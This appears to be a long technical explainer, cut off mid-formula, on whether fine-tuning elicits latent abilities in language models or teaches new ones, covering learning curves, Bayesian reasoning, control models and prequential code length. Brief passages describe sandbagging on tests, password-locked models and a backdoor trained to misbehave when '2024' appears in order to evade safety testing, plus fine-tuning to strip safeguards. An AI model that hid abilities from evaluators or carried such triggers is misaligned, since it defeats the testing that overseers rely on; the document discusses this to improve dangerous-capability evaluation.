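# Learning curves and sample efficiency as tests of whether fine-tuning elicited an ability or taught it

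## What it means to elicit an ability and what it means to teach one

Testers often find that a language model fails at a task but succeeds after a little more training on a small set of examples. The extra training may have taught the model an ability it lacked, or it may only have elicited one that the model already had but the testers' questions had not brought out. The trained model's answers may look the same in either case, so researchers use the speed of learning as a clue. They usually treat success after very few examples as a sign that the model already had the ability.

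### Training, loss and learning curves

Developers build a language model in stages. The largest is usually pre-training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns input into output) to improve its predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field with over 100 expert contributors, says this stage involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but has not been trained further for any particular job.

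Fine-tuning is further training of a pre-trained model on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. Each example is often a demonstration, meaning a task together with a good answer. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights much as pre-training does, and it has no separate setting for eliciting an existing ability rather than teaching a new one.

Error in training is usually measured by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer before training on that example. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, one eighth gives 3 bits, and a probability of 1 gives zero. A learning curve plots the loss, or a measure of performance such as the share of correct answers, against the number of training examples or steps. A model is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer examples to reach a given performance.

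A learning curve can improve quickly just because the model is learning the answer format. Suppose a test accepts only answers of the form "The answer is 12", and a model that can do the sums writes "12". A few examples will teach it the format, and its score will jump. A model that cannot do the sums will learn the format just as fast, and its loss will drop too, because the loss partly measures wording. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer when measuring ability.

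### Showing an ability and possessing it

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, knew of no rigorous account of what it means for a model to "have" an ability. They offered an informal one for their experiments on models that perform well only when a secret password is in the prompt. On their account, a model shows an ability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the ability if it shows it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. For example, if the task is to translate single words from French to English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not, because the dictionary would supply the translations.

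Models sometimes fail to show abilities they have. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Those models could evidently do better, so a tester who introduced themselves the same way would have underestimated them.

The paper that proposes this definition points out an awkward consequence. One good prompt is enough to prove that a model has an ability, but proving that it lacks the ability would require ruling out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of.

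"Reasonable" also has no clear limit. A prompt with three sample translations seems fair, but one with three thousand starts to look like the dictionary. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) treats this as a matter of degree and measures how far away an ability is by the length of the soft prompt that the task needs. A soft prompt is a string of artificial tokens (a token is the unit of text a model reads, roughly a word or part of one) that an algorithm tunes while the model's weights stay fixed. Repeating a single token needed only a very short one, while performance at chess kept improving with hundreds of tuned tokens. But someone still has to decide how far away an ability can be before the model no longer counts as having it.

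Greenblatt and colleagues' definition excludes abilities that a little fine-tuning would reveal but no reasonable prompt would. They say it covers what someone could exploit by prompting a model, not by training it. The literature therefore uses "latent" in a narrow sense, for abilities that some reasonable but untried prompt would reveal, and in a wide sense that also includes abilities that light fine-tuning would reveal. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* uses the wide sense.

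The wide sense is the natural one for fine-tuning, but it can make the rule of thumb circular. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) formally define a similar sense in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They count an ability in a pre-trained model as relevant to a task if fine-tuning can turn it into correct answers using far less data than pre-training used. This definition is sensible for studying what fine-tuning changes inside a model, which was their purpose. But nearly all fine-tuning uses far less data than pre-training, and they think it unlikely that a pre-trained model will lack every ability relevant to a new task. If "the model already had it" simply means "the model learns it from little data", then fast learning can't be evidence that the model already had the ability, because the two are the same by definition. For the rule of thumb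 to be informative, having the ability must mean something that could have been true or false before anyone ran the training.

With that proviso, eliciting is getting a model to show an ability it had before the training, and teaching is giving it one it lacked. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the kind of training does not determine which of these happens. It disputes the common assumption that imitating demonstrations only elicits abilities, while reinforcement learning (training by reward for good outputs) discovers new ones. Good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, and reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only make existing behaviour more frequent.

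### The rule of thumb as an argument

Spelled out, the reasoning from fast learning to latent ability runs as follows:

1. The model failed the task under every prompt that the testers tried.
2. After fine-tuning on a few examples, it succeeded.
3. A model without the ability would have needed many more examples.
4. Therefore the model probably had the ability before the fine-tuning.

People who use the rule usually mention the observations in (1) and (2) and draw the conclusion without stating premise (3). But the conclusion depends on (3), which is a claim about how other models that lack the ability would have done on the same data, rather than about the model under test.

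Donoway and colleagues give a simple picture of why (3) might be true. Suppose a model could reply to "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem", or "2 × 2". All are correct, and the model lacks only the information about which kind of reply is wanted, which one example can supply. If there were eight equally likely kinds of reply, a well-chosen example could remove three bits of uncertainty. A model with no grasp of addition would need more than one example, because a single example does not contain the rules of addition.

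In the French case, a model is fine-tuned on fifty word pairs and tested on other words. Except where those words resemble their English equivalents, the model could not have worked out their meanings from the fifty pairs. If it translates them well, it must have learned the vocabulary in pre-training, and (3) is close to certain. With a made-up code that writes every English word backwards, fifty pairs may well be enough to convey the whole rule, so a model that had never seen the code could learn it quickly. In this case, (3) is doubtful, and the same fast learning proves little.

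One training run can both elicit an ability and teach something new. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on the nature of capability elicitation via fine-tuning* describes an experiment with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that can judge whether a text is positive or negative when asked to. The prompt in the experiment asked only for an "evaluation", and the fine-tuning data were 256 tweets with one-word labels. In one version the labels were "Positive" and "Negative"; in another they were "Horizontal" and "Vertical". The model learned both sets of labels well enough to apply them to new tweets. It could surely already tell which tweets were positive, but surely had to learn from the training data that "Horizontal" meant positive. A test that only counted training examples would classify both the ability and the convention as elicited.

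The post also states the hidden premise more openly than most. It describes a dataset for elicitation as one "wildly insufficient to train a model from random initialization", that is, from random weights with no pre-training. This is a weaker claim than (3). An untrained network lacks English as well as the ability in question. When a pre-trained model does better, pre-training has clearly contributed something, but it may have contributed only enough English to read the instructions.

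In practice, people rely heavily on loose comparisons of this kind. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, notes that reinforcement learning on a few thousand prompts can far surpass the mathematics scores that an earlier effort reached with millions of training samples. It presents this as support for the view that the training reinforces abilities already latent after pre-training. That view may be right, but the comparison doesn't show how a model without the ability would have done on the same few thousand prompts. The two efforts also differ in training method and much else besides the number of samples. And a prompt in reinforcement learning isn't one example in the ordinary sense, since the model typically makes many attempts at it and gets a reward for each.

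### How much fast learning should change an evaluator's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much depends on that comparison. Take an invented case. Evaluators think there is a 20 percent chance that a model has some latent ability, which is odds of 1 to 4. They fine-tune it on fifty examples and it learns fast. The rule is:

odds after = odds before × (chance of fast learning if the ability is latent ÷ chance of fast learning if it is absent)

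If a latent ability produces fast learning 90 percent of the time, and models without the ability learn this fast 30 percent of the time, then observing fast learning multiplies the odds that the ability was present by 3. Prior odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 percent, so the ability is still more likely absent than present. If models without the ability learn this fast only 3 percent of the time, the factor is 30, the odds become 30 to 4, and the probability rises to about 88 percent, even though the model and its learning curve are the same. Raising the 90 percent to 100 would have much less effect, increasing the factor only from 3 to 3.3.

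The starting probability also matters. If it was 1 in 100, for example, even the factor of 30 raises it to only about 23 percent.

Slow learning is also evidence, in this case that the ability was absent. With the same figures, learning is slow for 10 percent of latent abilities and 70 percent of absent ones, so slow learning divides the odds that the ability was latent by 7. If 3 percent of absent abilities were learned quickly instead of 30 percent, it would divide the odds by about 10. Reducing the share of latent abilities that surface slowly from 10 percent to 1 percent would have a much larger effect, with slow learning then dividing the odds by 70 or more. Evaluators therefore need good data on models that have an ability but hide it if they want to rule the ability out, whereas establishing that it was present requires good data on models that lack it.

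### Why evaluators care

Much of the interest in the question comes from people who test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model's failure on such a test is reassuring only if the model failed because it lacks the ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful ability, and that the worst behaviour a test finds is a lower bound on the worst a model could produce.

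Donoway and colleagues argue that the distinction matters for safety because it affects how much data and computing an attacker needs. If a model fails a test of a dangerous ability because it refuses to answer or because nobody found the right prompt, anyone who can fine-tune it may be able to surface the ability with a handful of examples and very little computing. If the model lacks the ability, removing its refusals doesn't help an attacker, who must find the data and pay for the training that would supply it. *Bits That Count*, a companion paper on measuring how much a model learns, makes the same argument for a lay audience.

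Many people can fine-tune a model. Many developers publish their models' weights, which the International AI Safety Report stresses nobody can recall afterwards, and some companies that keep their weights private sell fine-tuning as a service. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of published text models that someone has fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. Fine-tuning can also be cheap. The International AI Safety Report puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost of one reported fine-tuning run at the Chinese company DeepSeek at about $10,000. That run trained a model on a stronger model's outputs, so it may have taught as well as elicited, and it was cheap partly because the stronger model had already produced the data. For a dangerous ability, getting good data may be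 the hard part. The International AI Safety Report also notes that removing harmful material before training can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences that developers add later, which fits the idea that supplying an absent ability is harder than releasing a suppressed one.

Whether fine-tuning elicits an ability or teaches it does not seem to matter to an evaluator worried about malicious fine-tuning, since a model that fifty examples can make dangerous is a problem either way. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, separates this worry from a second one, where the distinction does matter. Evaluators also want to know what the model might do if some input in ordinary use unlocked behaviour that the tests had missed, for instance because the model was sandbagging (performing below its true ability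 on a test). Nobody fine-tunes the model in that scenario, so an ability that the evaluators' own training put there is not evidence about this risk. Redwood gives the example of training a model to evade safety testing by behaving badly whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. The model might learn this easily, but so, probably, would GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019. The factor in Bayes' rule is therefore close to 1 here, and the evaluators know about as much as they did before.

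## Comparing learning curves with those of untrained and smaller models

Fast learning is good evidence of a latent ability only if a model without the ability would have learned more slowly. Researchers can test this directly by training a control model, one they believe lacks the ability, on the same examples. In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) built a set of tests around this comparison to find out whether language models pick up simple kinds of reasoning, such as comparing two numbers, in pre-training.

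### The oLMpics tests

Their models belonged to two families, BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in a missing word in a sentence. The families share an architecture, but RoBERTa's developers trained it on ten times as much text. In the age-comparison task, the sentence gives the ages of the speaker and another person. The model must choose "younger" or "older" to fill the gap, so guessing is right half the time.

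Talmor and colleagues first tested each model before any fine-tuning. They took success as evidence that the model had the skill, but did not take failure as evidence that it lacked the skill, because the wording might have been unlike the model's pre-training text. They then fine-tuned the models on increasing numbers of examples, in most tasks 62, 125, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, and averaged the results over several runs. In the age-comparison task, the training ages ran from 43 to 120 and the test ages from 15 to 38, so memorising the training pairs would not help.

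Each model has a body, which turns a sentence into a long list of numbers called its representation, and a small final network called the head, which uses that list to choose a word. Talmor and colleagues froze the body and trained only the head, so training could change how the model used the information in the representation but could not add any. This left less room for teaching than ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight. But even a small head can learn a good deal from 4,000 examples, so the experiments still needed controls.

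Talmor and colleagues compared whole curves by reducing each one to a weighted average of its seven accuracies. They gave the most weight to the smallest training sets, because early accuracy depends more on what the model could do before fine-tuning. The table applies their weights to two invented models that end at the same accuracy.

| Training examples | Weight | Model A, % correct | Model B, % correct |
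|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 0.23 | 80 | 50 |
| 125 | 0.20 | 88 | 50 |
| 250 | 0.17 | 92 | 55 |
| 500 | 0.14 | 94 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 95 | 80 |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 95 | 90 |
| 4,000 | 0.07 | 95 | 95 |
| **Weighted score** | | **89.5** | **62.6** |

Model A's score is 0.23 × 80 + 0.20 × 88 and so on down the column. Someone who looked only at the bottom row would rate the two models equal. A model that guesses throughout scores 50 rather than zero, so B's score is only 12.6 points better than guessing. A high start and a steep climb can also produce the same score, since a model that got 89.5 percent at every size would tie with A. The score is loosely related to prequential code length, which measures early learning in bits.

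As a control without pre-training, Talmor and colleagues kept the same kind of head but replaced the body with GloVe vectors, a ready-made list of 50 numbers for each word. The vectors carry some information about what words mean, but this baseline has had no earlier training in reading sentences. They also gave each pre-trained model a "no language" version of the task, which keeps only the two ages and the gap and replaces "older" and "younger" with the nonsense words "blah" and "ya". If a model learns this version just as fast, its speed doesn't come from knowing English, and it is probably learning the comparison from the examples.

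These are the results for comparing ages. "Large" and "Base" are model sizes, and BERT-WWM is a variant of BERT whose pre-training hid whole words rather than fragments. The last column gives the drop in accuracy on the "no language" version, averaged with the same weights as the score.

| Model | % correct with no training | Weighted score | Best accuracy, % | Points lost without language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
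| RoBERTa-Large | 98 | 98 | 100 | 51 |
| BERT-WWM | 70 | 82 | 100 | 15 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 68 | 75 | 91 | 25 |
| BERT-Large | 50 | 52 | 57 | 0 |
| BERT-Base | 49 | 49 | 50 | 0 |
| Baseline without pre-training | 49 | 58 | 79 | 0 |

RoBERTa-Large could already do the task, so fine-tuning barely improved its performance. Its accuracy fell to chance without the sentence, which means its skill depended on the words. BERT-WWM also reached 100 percent accuracy, but it started at 70 percent and lost only 15 points when nearly all the language was removed. Talmor and colleagues conclude that BERT-WWM learned the task partly during fine-tuning. RoBERTa-Base, a smaller model, started at about the same accuracy as BERT-WWM and improved more slowly.

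The baseline started at chance and reached 79 percent from the examples alone. So a rise from 50 to 79 percent after 4,000 examples would not have been evidence of a latent ability in a pre-trained model. BERT-Large and BERT-Base did worse than the baseline, which Talmor and colleagues meant as a lower bound. With the body frozen, the head can only use what the representation makes available, and the plain word vectors apparently encoded the ages in a more usable form.

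On other tasks, the pre-trained models' curves would have been misleading without the baseline. In one, the model had to choose among "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" and "always" to say, for example, how often chickens have horns. BERT-WWM rose from 10 to 57 percent and the baseline from 20 to 56, so BERT-WWM's rise is little evidence that fine-tuning elicited an ability it already had. On questions that require combining two facts, such as when a given musician's band first formed, the control without pre-training reached 54 percent and beat all five pre-trained models.

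Beating the baseline also did not prove that a model had the ability before fine-tuning. On a task of identifying the oldest of three people, BERT-WWM started at chance and reached 65 percent as the training set approached 4,000 examples, while the baseline got no higher than 48 percent. Pre-training evidently helped, but Talmor and colleagues concluded that the model had learned the task during fine-tuning, because it improved so late.

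They also tested RoBERTa-Large on birth years instead of ages. With no training, its accuracy fell from 98 percent to 76 percent. When they put typical ages into the birth-year sentence (a person "born in" 21 or 35), it fell to 12 percent, far worse than guessing, apparently because the model compared the numbers as ages regardless of the wording. The 98 percent therefore did not show that the model could compare numbers in general.

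### What different controls rule out

A control network with random weights has the same architecture, fine-tuning examples and training procedure as the tested model, but nothing from pre-training. If it learns just as fast, the examples were enough on their own, which might happen with a very simple rule. But a random network has learned neither French nor English, so it will almost certainly learn fifty French–English word pairs more slowly than a pre-trained model, even if that model never learned French. Slower learning by the control is informative only if the control had some chance of learning as fast as the tested model.

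A smaller pre-trained model from the same family is a stronger baseline than an untrained one. It has usually learned from similar text, can read the instructions and can pick up the answer format. If it learns much more slowly than the tested model, a basic grasp of English can't explain the difference, though size still could. If it learns just as fast, either both models already have the ability or the task is easy to teach. Evaluators therefore need an independent reason to think that the smaller model lacks the ability.

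Comparing the model with an earlier checkpoint, a copy saved partway through pre-training, avoids the difference in size. The checkpoint has the same architecture and was trained on part of the same text. If the final model learns a task from fifty examples and the checkpoint needs five thousand, the difference comes from the rest of pre-training. The model may have acquired the ability during that time, but it also improved at almost everything else, which could explain the faster learning.

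Researchers can also keep the same model and shuffle the labels, so that each input is paired with another example's answer. The format and the frequency of each answer stay the same, but the inputs no longer predict the answers. Any improvement on new test items must then come from the format or from favouring common answers. Favouring common answers can help even in mathematics. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) calculated that always giving the most common training-set answer would score 2.6 percent on the test set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. But shuffled labels can't separate eliciting from teaching, because a model needs correct labels whether it already had the rule or learns it from the examples.

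### How much data pre-training is worth

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the advantage of a pre-trained model over an untrained one in units of data. They trained some models from random weights on code in the programming language Python. They pre-trained others on ordinary text first and then fine-tuned them on Python. The "effective data transferred" is the amount of extra Python that an untrained model of the same size would have needed to match the pre-trained one's loss. When Python was scarce, this formula fitted the results well:

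D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

Here D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data, both measured in characters. N is the number of weights in the model, excluding those that encode vocabulary and position. For transfer from text to Python, they estimated k at 19,000, α at 0.18 and β at 0.38.

For a model with 40 million weights fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, 300,000^0.18 is about 9.7 and 40,000,000^0.38 is about 774, so D_T is about 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or 142 million characters. Pre-training on text was therefore equivalent to about 475 times as much Python as the model saw in fine-tuning. Hernandez and colleagues use the same example and read a ratio of about 1,000 from the measured curves, so the formula is accurate only to within a factor of about two here. With ten times as much fine-tuning data, the formula gives a ratio of about 72. The advantage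 of pre-training is greatest when there are few examples, which is also when people apply the rule of thumb.

This is a problem for using an untrained network as the control. The models pretrained on text had seen hardly any Python, yet they learned it as if they had been given hundreds of times more of it than they had. Hernandez and colleagues considered whether stray Python in the text might explain this. Before fine-tuning, their larger models did about as well on Python as an untrained model would after learning from an amount of Python equal to 0.3 percent of the text. If the text had contained that much, adding another 0.3 percent should have doubled the effective data. Instead, the effective data grew by a factor of 4.5, so they conclude that most of the benefit came from the ordinary text. Some of that benefit is easy to explain, since programmers write comments and name functions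 in English. But a model that has learned English useful for programming may still be far from able to program.

Pre-training on data closer to the task helped more. For the same small model and the same 300,000 characters, pre-training on a mixture of text and other programming languages provided an estimated 546 million characters of effective data, nearly four times as much as pre-training on text alone. So the advantage grows gradually as pre-training gets closer to the task, and no particular value of D_T marks the point where an ability becomes latent.

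The formula is also uncertain for very small fine-tuning sets. The smallest sets Hernandez and colleagues used contained about 100,000 tokens, far more than fifty short demonstrations, and they call their own extrapolations to a few hundred characters speculative. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) compares their formula with another, in which the loss depends separately on the amounts of pre-training and fine-tuning data. Under that formula, a given amount of pre-training has the same effect as multiplying the fine-tuning data by a fixed factor, however small the set, whereas in Hernandez and colleagues' formula the factor rises as the set shrinks. The two formulas therefore predict quite different handicaps for an untrained control given only a handful of examples.

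Pre-training can hurt performance when there is a lot of fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues found that when Python was plentiful, their smallest pre-trained models ended up performing worse than models of the same size trained only on Python. They call this "ossification" and suggest that pre-training can make the weights harder to adapt. More tuning might have fixed this, but they did not investigate. So when an initially untrained control does better after millions of examples, this doesn't show that the pre-trained model lacked the ability at the start.

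### Twenty-nine reasoning traces

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses smaller pre-trained models as controls to test whether the reasoning skills that AI companies produce with expensive reinforcement learning are new or were already latent. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, on reasoning traces. These were long worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Fine-tuning on as few as 29 traces recovered a substantial part of the reasoning performance in the version with 32 billion weights, but the versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion improved only slightly or got worse.

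The small models' loss on held-out traces fell, which counts against the idea that they had failed to take in the data. They became better at predicting the traces but not at solving the problems.

A shortage of adjustable weights can't explain why the small models gained less than the 32-billion-weight model. To test this explanation, the researchers fine-tuned the larger model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The rank of a LoRA limits how complicated the change to each weight matrix can be. At rank 1, the lowest, each change is the product of one column of numbers and one row. The rank-1 LoRA had about 10 million trainable weights, 0.03 percent as many as the model itself, and still produced substantial gains. Ordinary fine-tuning of a 1.5-billion-weight model can adjust about 150 times that many weights.

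*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) reports scores for a similar run on the same 32-billion-weight model, with 1,000 traces instead of 29. On problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, the score rose from 23 to 50 percent, compared with 60 percent when every weight was trainable. On the easier MATH500 problems, it rose from 83 to 91 percent, compared with 92. The model's starting scores, rather than how fast it learned, clearly show that it was capable at mathematics before either kind of training.

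A rank-1 LoRA is small compared with a model of 32 billion weights, but it could still store 29 traces many times over. At 16 bits per weight, its 10 million weights can hold 160 million bits. Ward and colleagues' 1,000 traces came to roughly 10 million tokens, so 29 traces of similar length would be about 290,000 tokens, or under 6 million bits even at a generous 20 bits per token. The number of traces, not the LoRA's size, therefore limits how much the run could have taught, though 29 traces still contain a lot of text because each is thousands of words long.

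Experiments that train far fewer weights put a tighter limit on how much fine-tuning could have taught the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands can recover 95 percent. A hundred weights at 16 bits each hold 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. Anything else the model needed must have been in the weights that were not trained, although for some tasks 1,600 bits might be plenty to correct the format of the answers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, also question whether a model needs even a rank-1 LoRA to learn to reason.

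Small models seem to need larger changes. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) reports that on models of up to 1.5 billion weights, low-rank LoRAs failed to improve reasoning where high-rank ones did better. This could be because large models already have a reasoning ability that fine-tuning can elicit, while small models must learn it. It could also be because a large model's fixed weights compute more useful things, so a small adjustment achieves more on any task, including a new one. The rank-1 run does not separate these explanations, because the original 32 billion weights still do nearly all the computation.

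### Fine-tuning weaker models to predict stronger ones

On some tasks, models score no better than chance until they reach a certain strength, and then start to improve. Researchers call this emergence. Snell and colleagues wanted to predict when it would happen using only models that still failed. They fine-tuned smaller models and earlier checkpoints, and found that fine-tuning made emergence happen earlier. Checkpoints that failed with a few examples in the prompt succeeded after fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on more examples allowed weaker checkpoints to succeed.

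They describe a model's strength by its pre-training loss L, where lower is better, and its accuracy by two straight lines that meet at a corner:

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is roughly the accuracy of guessing, A is how steeply accuracy rises once it starts to, and E is the loss at which that happens. The corner E moves with the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants to estimate for each task. After fitting both formulas to fine-tuned models, they set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives a prediction of how good a model must be to do the task without any fine-tuning.

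They tried this on four standard tests, using checkpoints of the open model OpenLLaMA with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. They fitted the formulas to the smallest size and checked the predictions against the larger ones. On GSM8K and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the method worked even when the strongest model in the fit had used only about a quarter of the pre-training computation at which the ability emerged. On a test of common sense and one of grammar, it could predict emergence only up to about twice the computation used by the strongest model in the fit. They also applied the method to the difficult coding test APPS, where even the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 solved only 0.16 percent of the problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion weights, but had no model of that size to test the prediction.

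These predictions suggest that a weak model's performance after fine-tuning depends on how far pre-training has already taken it towards the ability. If the fine-tuning examples had taught the whole skill, it would be odd if the results predicted when later models could do the task without them. But a checkpoint that needs several hundred examples may have most, but not all, of the components of the skill and learn the rest from the examples. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brings out existing abilities or speeds up a change that further pre-training would have made, and they don't know why it moves the point of emergence.

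In their experiments, models of different sizes with the same pre-training loss did about equally well after fine-tuning. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) shows that this does not hold everywhere, so evaluators who match a control on pre-training loss still need to consider its size. The researchers mixed an artificial task into the pre-training text at different frequencies. When the task was fairly common, models of all sizes learned it in much the same way, though the larger ones needed fewer examples. When it was as rare as one instance per batch (the group of texts a model processes between updates to its weights), the smaller models' progress stalled one after another, and larger models did better even at the same overall language loss.

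### Latent ability or general learning speed

An untrained network is a weak control because pre-training speeds up nearly all learning. A smaller model is a better control, but larger models learn even new material faster. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) trained models of several sizes on the same text, counted how often each fact appeared in it, and measured how many appearances each model needed to learn a fact. Size made little difference for common facts, but larger models needed fewer appearances to learn rare ones. Latent knowledge can't explain this difference, because all the models started training without any of the facts.

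The 29-trace result therefore has two possible explanations. The 32-billion-weight model may have had reasoning skills that the smaller ones lacked, or it may just have learned faster from worked solutions. The rank-1 run rules out only the simplest version of the second explanation, that a larger model learns faster because it has more weights to adjust. Although the results differed sharply, comparing models of different sizes does little to show that the larger one had some latent ability. That still seems the likelier explanation, if only because 29 problems can't cover much mathematics.

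Size alone doesn't produce the ability to compare ages. In the oLMpics tests, RoBERTa-Large was almost perfect at this before any fine-tuning, while BERT-Large, which has the same architecture, stayed near chance. The difference must come from pre-training, but RoBERTa's pre-training was longer and better tuned, so it may also have made the model better at learning in general.

Researchers could answer the objection by comparing the original model with a second one of the same size and architecture, pre-trained on as much text of similar quality but without the material relevant to the ability. If the original learns from fifty examples and the second model needs five thousand, neither size nor general pre-training can explain the difference. Researchers who study unlearning use a model of this kind, called the retrained reference, as their standard for true absence. However, a second pre-training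 run is expensive, and for an ability as diffuse as reasoning, nobody could say which texts to leave out.

Programming is an easier case because a model can be trained only on text written before it existed. *Introducing talkie*, a report from April 2026, describes a model with 13 billion weights that was pre-trained only on text from before 1931. The collection page for talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* lists a second model, with the same architecture and amount of training computation, that the developers trained on modern web text for comparison. The pre-1931 model can write a little Python if its prompt contains examples. In one published example, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The model surely had no latent ability to write Python, yet it picked up enough from a handful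 of examples to solve the problem.

Both twins have also been fine-tuned on records of software agents at work. *talkie-1930-coder*, the pre-1931 model fine-tuned on 100,000 of these records, solved an average of 20 out of 446 real software problems, or 4.48 percent. The modern twin, fine-tuned on records from the same source, solved 5.75 percent, or about 26 problems, according to Featherless' *talkie web coder*. The pre-1931 model solved between 16 and 23 problems depending on the run, so with that much fine-tuning data, the model that started without any programming nearly caught up. Comparing only final scores can therefore be misleading, but this result doesn't show which twin learned faster. To find out, someone would have to fine-tune both on 30, 300 and 3,000 records and compare the curves. The twins would still not be a perfect match, since their training texts differ in subject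 matter as well as date, as talkie-lm cautions.

Where no twin exists, evaluators could measure general learning speed separately, using a task that cannot have appeared in any model's training data, such as an invented code or facts about imaginary people. Suppose a large model needs 200 examples to learn the invented task and a small one needs 1,000, while on the real task the large model needs 30 and the small one 3,000. The large model learns the invented task 5 times faster and the real task 100 times faster, so general learning speed leaves a factor of 20 unexplained. A latent ability would explain it, but so would a poor choice of invented task, because the large model's general advantage may be bigger on hard material than on easy material, as it was for rare facts compared with common ones. Evaluators would need to test several invented tasks of different difficulty before they could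 rely much on the factor of 20.

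## Measuring in bits how much a model learned

The comparisons so far have counted training examples, but one example can contain far more information than another. A one-word label on a tweet may answer a single yes-or-no question, whereas each of the 29 reasoning traces ran to thousands of words. Even examples of the same length differ in how much they teach, because a model learns little from an answer to which it already assigned a high probability.

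Counting examples also requires a definition of success. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) defines it as reaching a target average loss on new data, and counts the examples a learner needs to get there. This gives "learned it in fifty examples" an exact meaning, but it ignores how the loss changed before that point. A learner that hovers just above the target from the second example on could score 50, and so could one that predicts no better than chance until the forty-ninth. A finer measure adds up the model's prediction loss over the course of learning.

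### Loss as the length of a message

The loss also measures how compactly an answer can be sent. If a sender and a receiver share the same predictions, the sender can transmit an answer in about as many bits as its loss, because likely answers get short codes. An answer with a predicted probability of 87 percent takes 0.2 bits. A fraction of a bit can't be sent on its own, but encoding many answers together takes very close to the sum of their losses.

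Donoway and colleagues explain fine-tuning with a story about two people, much as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks*, had done. Alice has a set of training questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. Each has a copy of the same base model, and they have agreed on every detail of the training procedure, down to the random numbers. Alice wants Bob to end up with her fine-tuned model. Sending him the weights would take an enormous file, so she sends the answers instead:

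1. Alice runs the current model on the next question and uses its predictions to encode the right answer.
2. Bob runs his identical copy, gets the same predictions and uses them to decode the answer.
3. Both train their copies on that example in the same way, so the copies stay identical.
4. They go on to the next question.

At the end, Bob has all the answers and the trained model. If Alice's procedure includes more passes over the same examples, Bob can do those without any further messages. The total length of her messages is the prequential code length:

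P = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ, where ℓᵢ = −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th question, yᵢ is its answer, and pᵢ₋₁ denotes the model's predictions after training on the first i − 1 examples. P is therefore the area under the loss curve during the first pass through the data.

Because Bob needs nothing else to rebuild the model, P also limits how much information the examples can have added to it. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) applies the same reasoning to whole language models and bounds the information in them by the area under the loss curve, however many weights they have. If Alice can send fifty short answers in 100 bits, fine-tuning on them cannot have added more than 100 bits to the model, even if it has 32 billion weights.

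### Subtracting what stays unpredictable

The prequential code length usually overstates how much a model learned, because it includes bits spent on things the model never learns to predict, such as mistakes in the training answers or which of several good answers was chosen. If the loss settles at 0.2 bits per example, every further example adds 0.2 bits to the code length even though the model has stopped improving.

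Blier and Ollivier suggested in 2018 that the prequential code contains a description of the model along with the data. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) makes this precise by proving that the prequential code length minus the final loss is at least a certain description length of the trained weights. So it makes sense to subtract, but researchers have disagreed about which quantities to use.

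Whitney and colleagues subtract a fixed target loss, ε, from the loss at each step and ignore steps where the result is negative. They call the total surplus description length:

SDL = sum over i = 1, 2, 3, … of max(Lᵢ − ε, 0)

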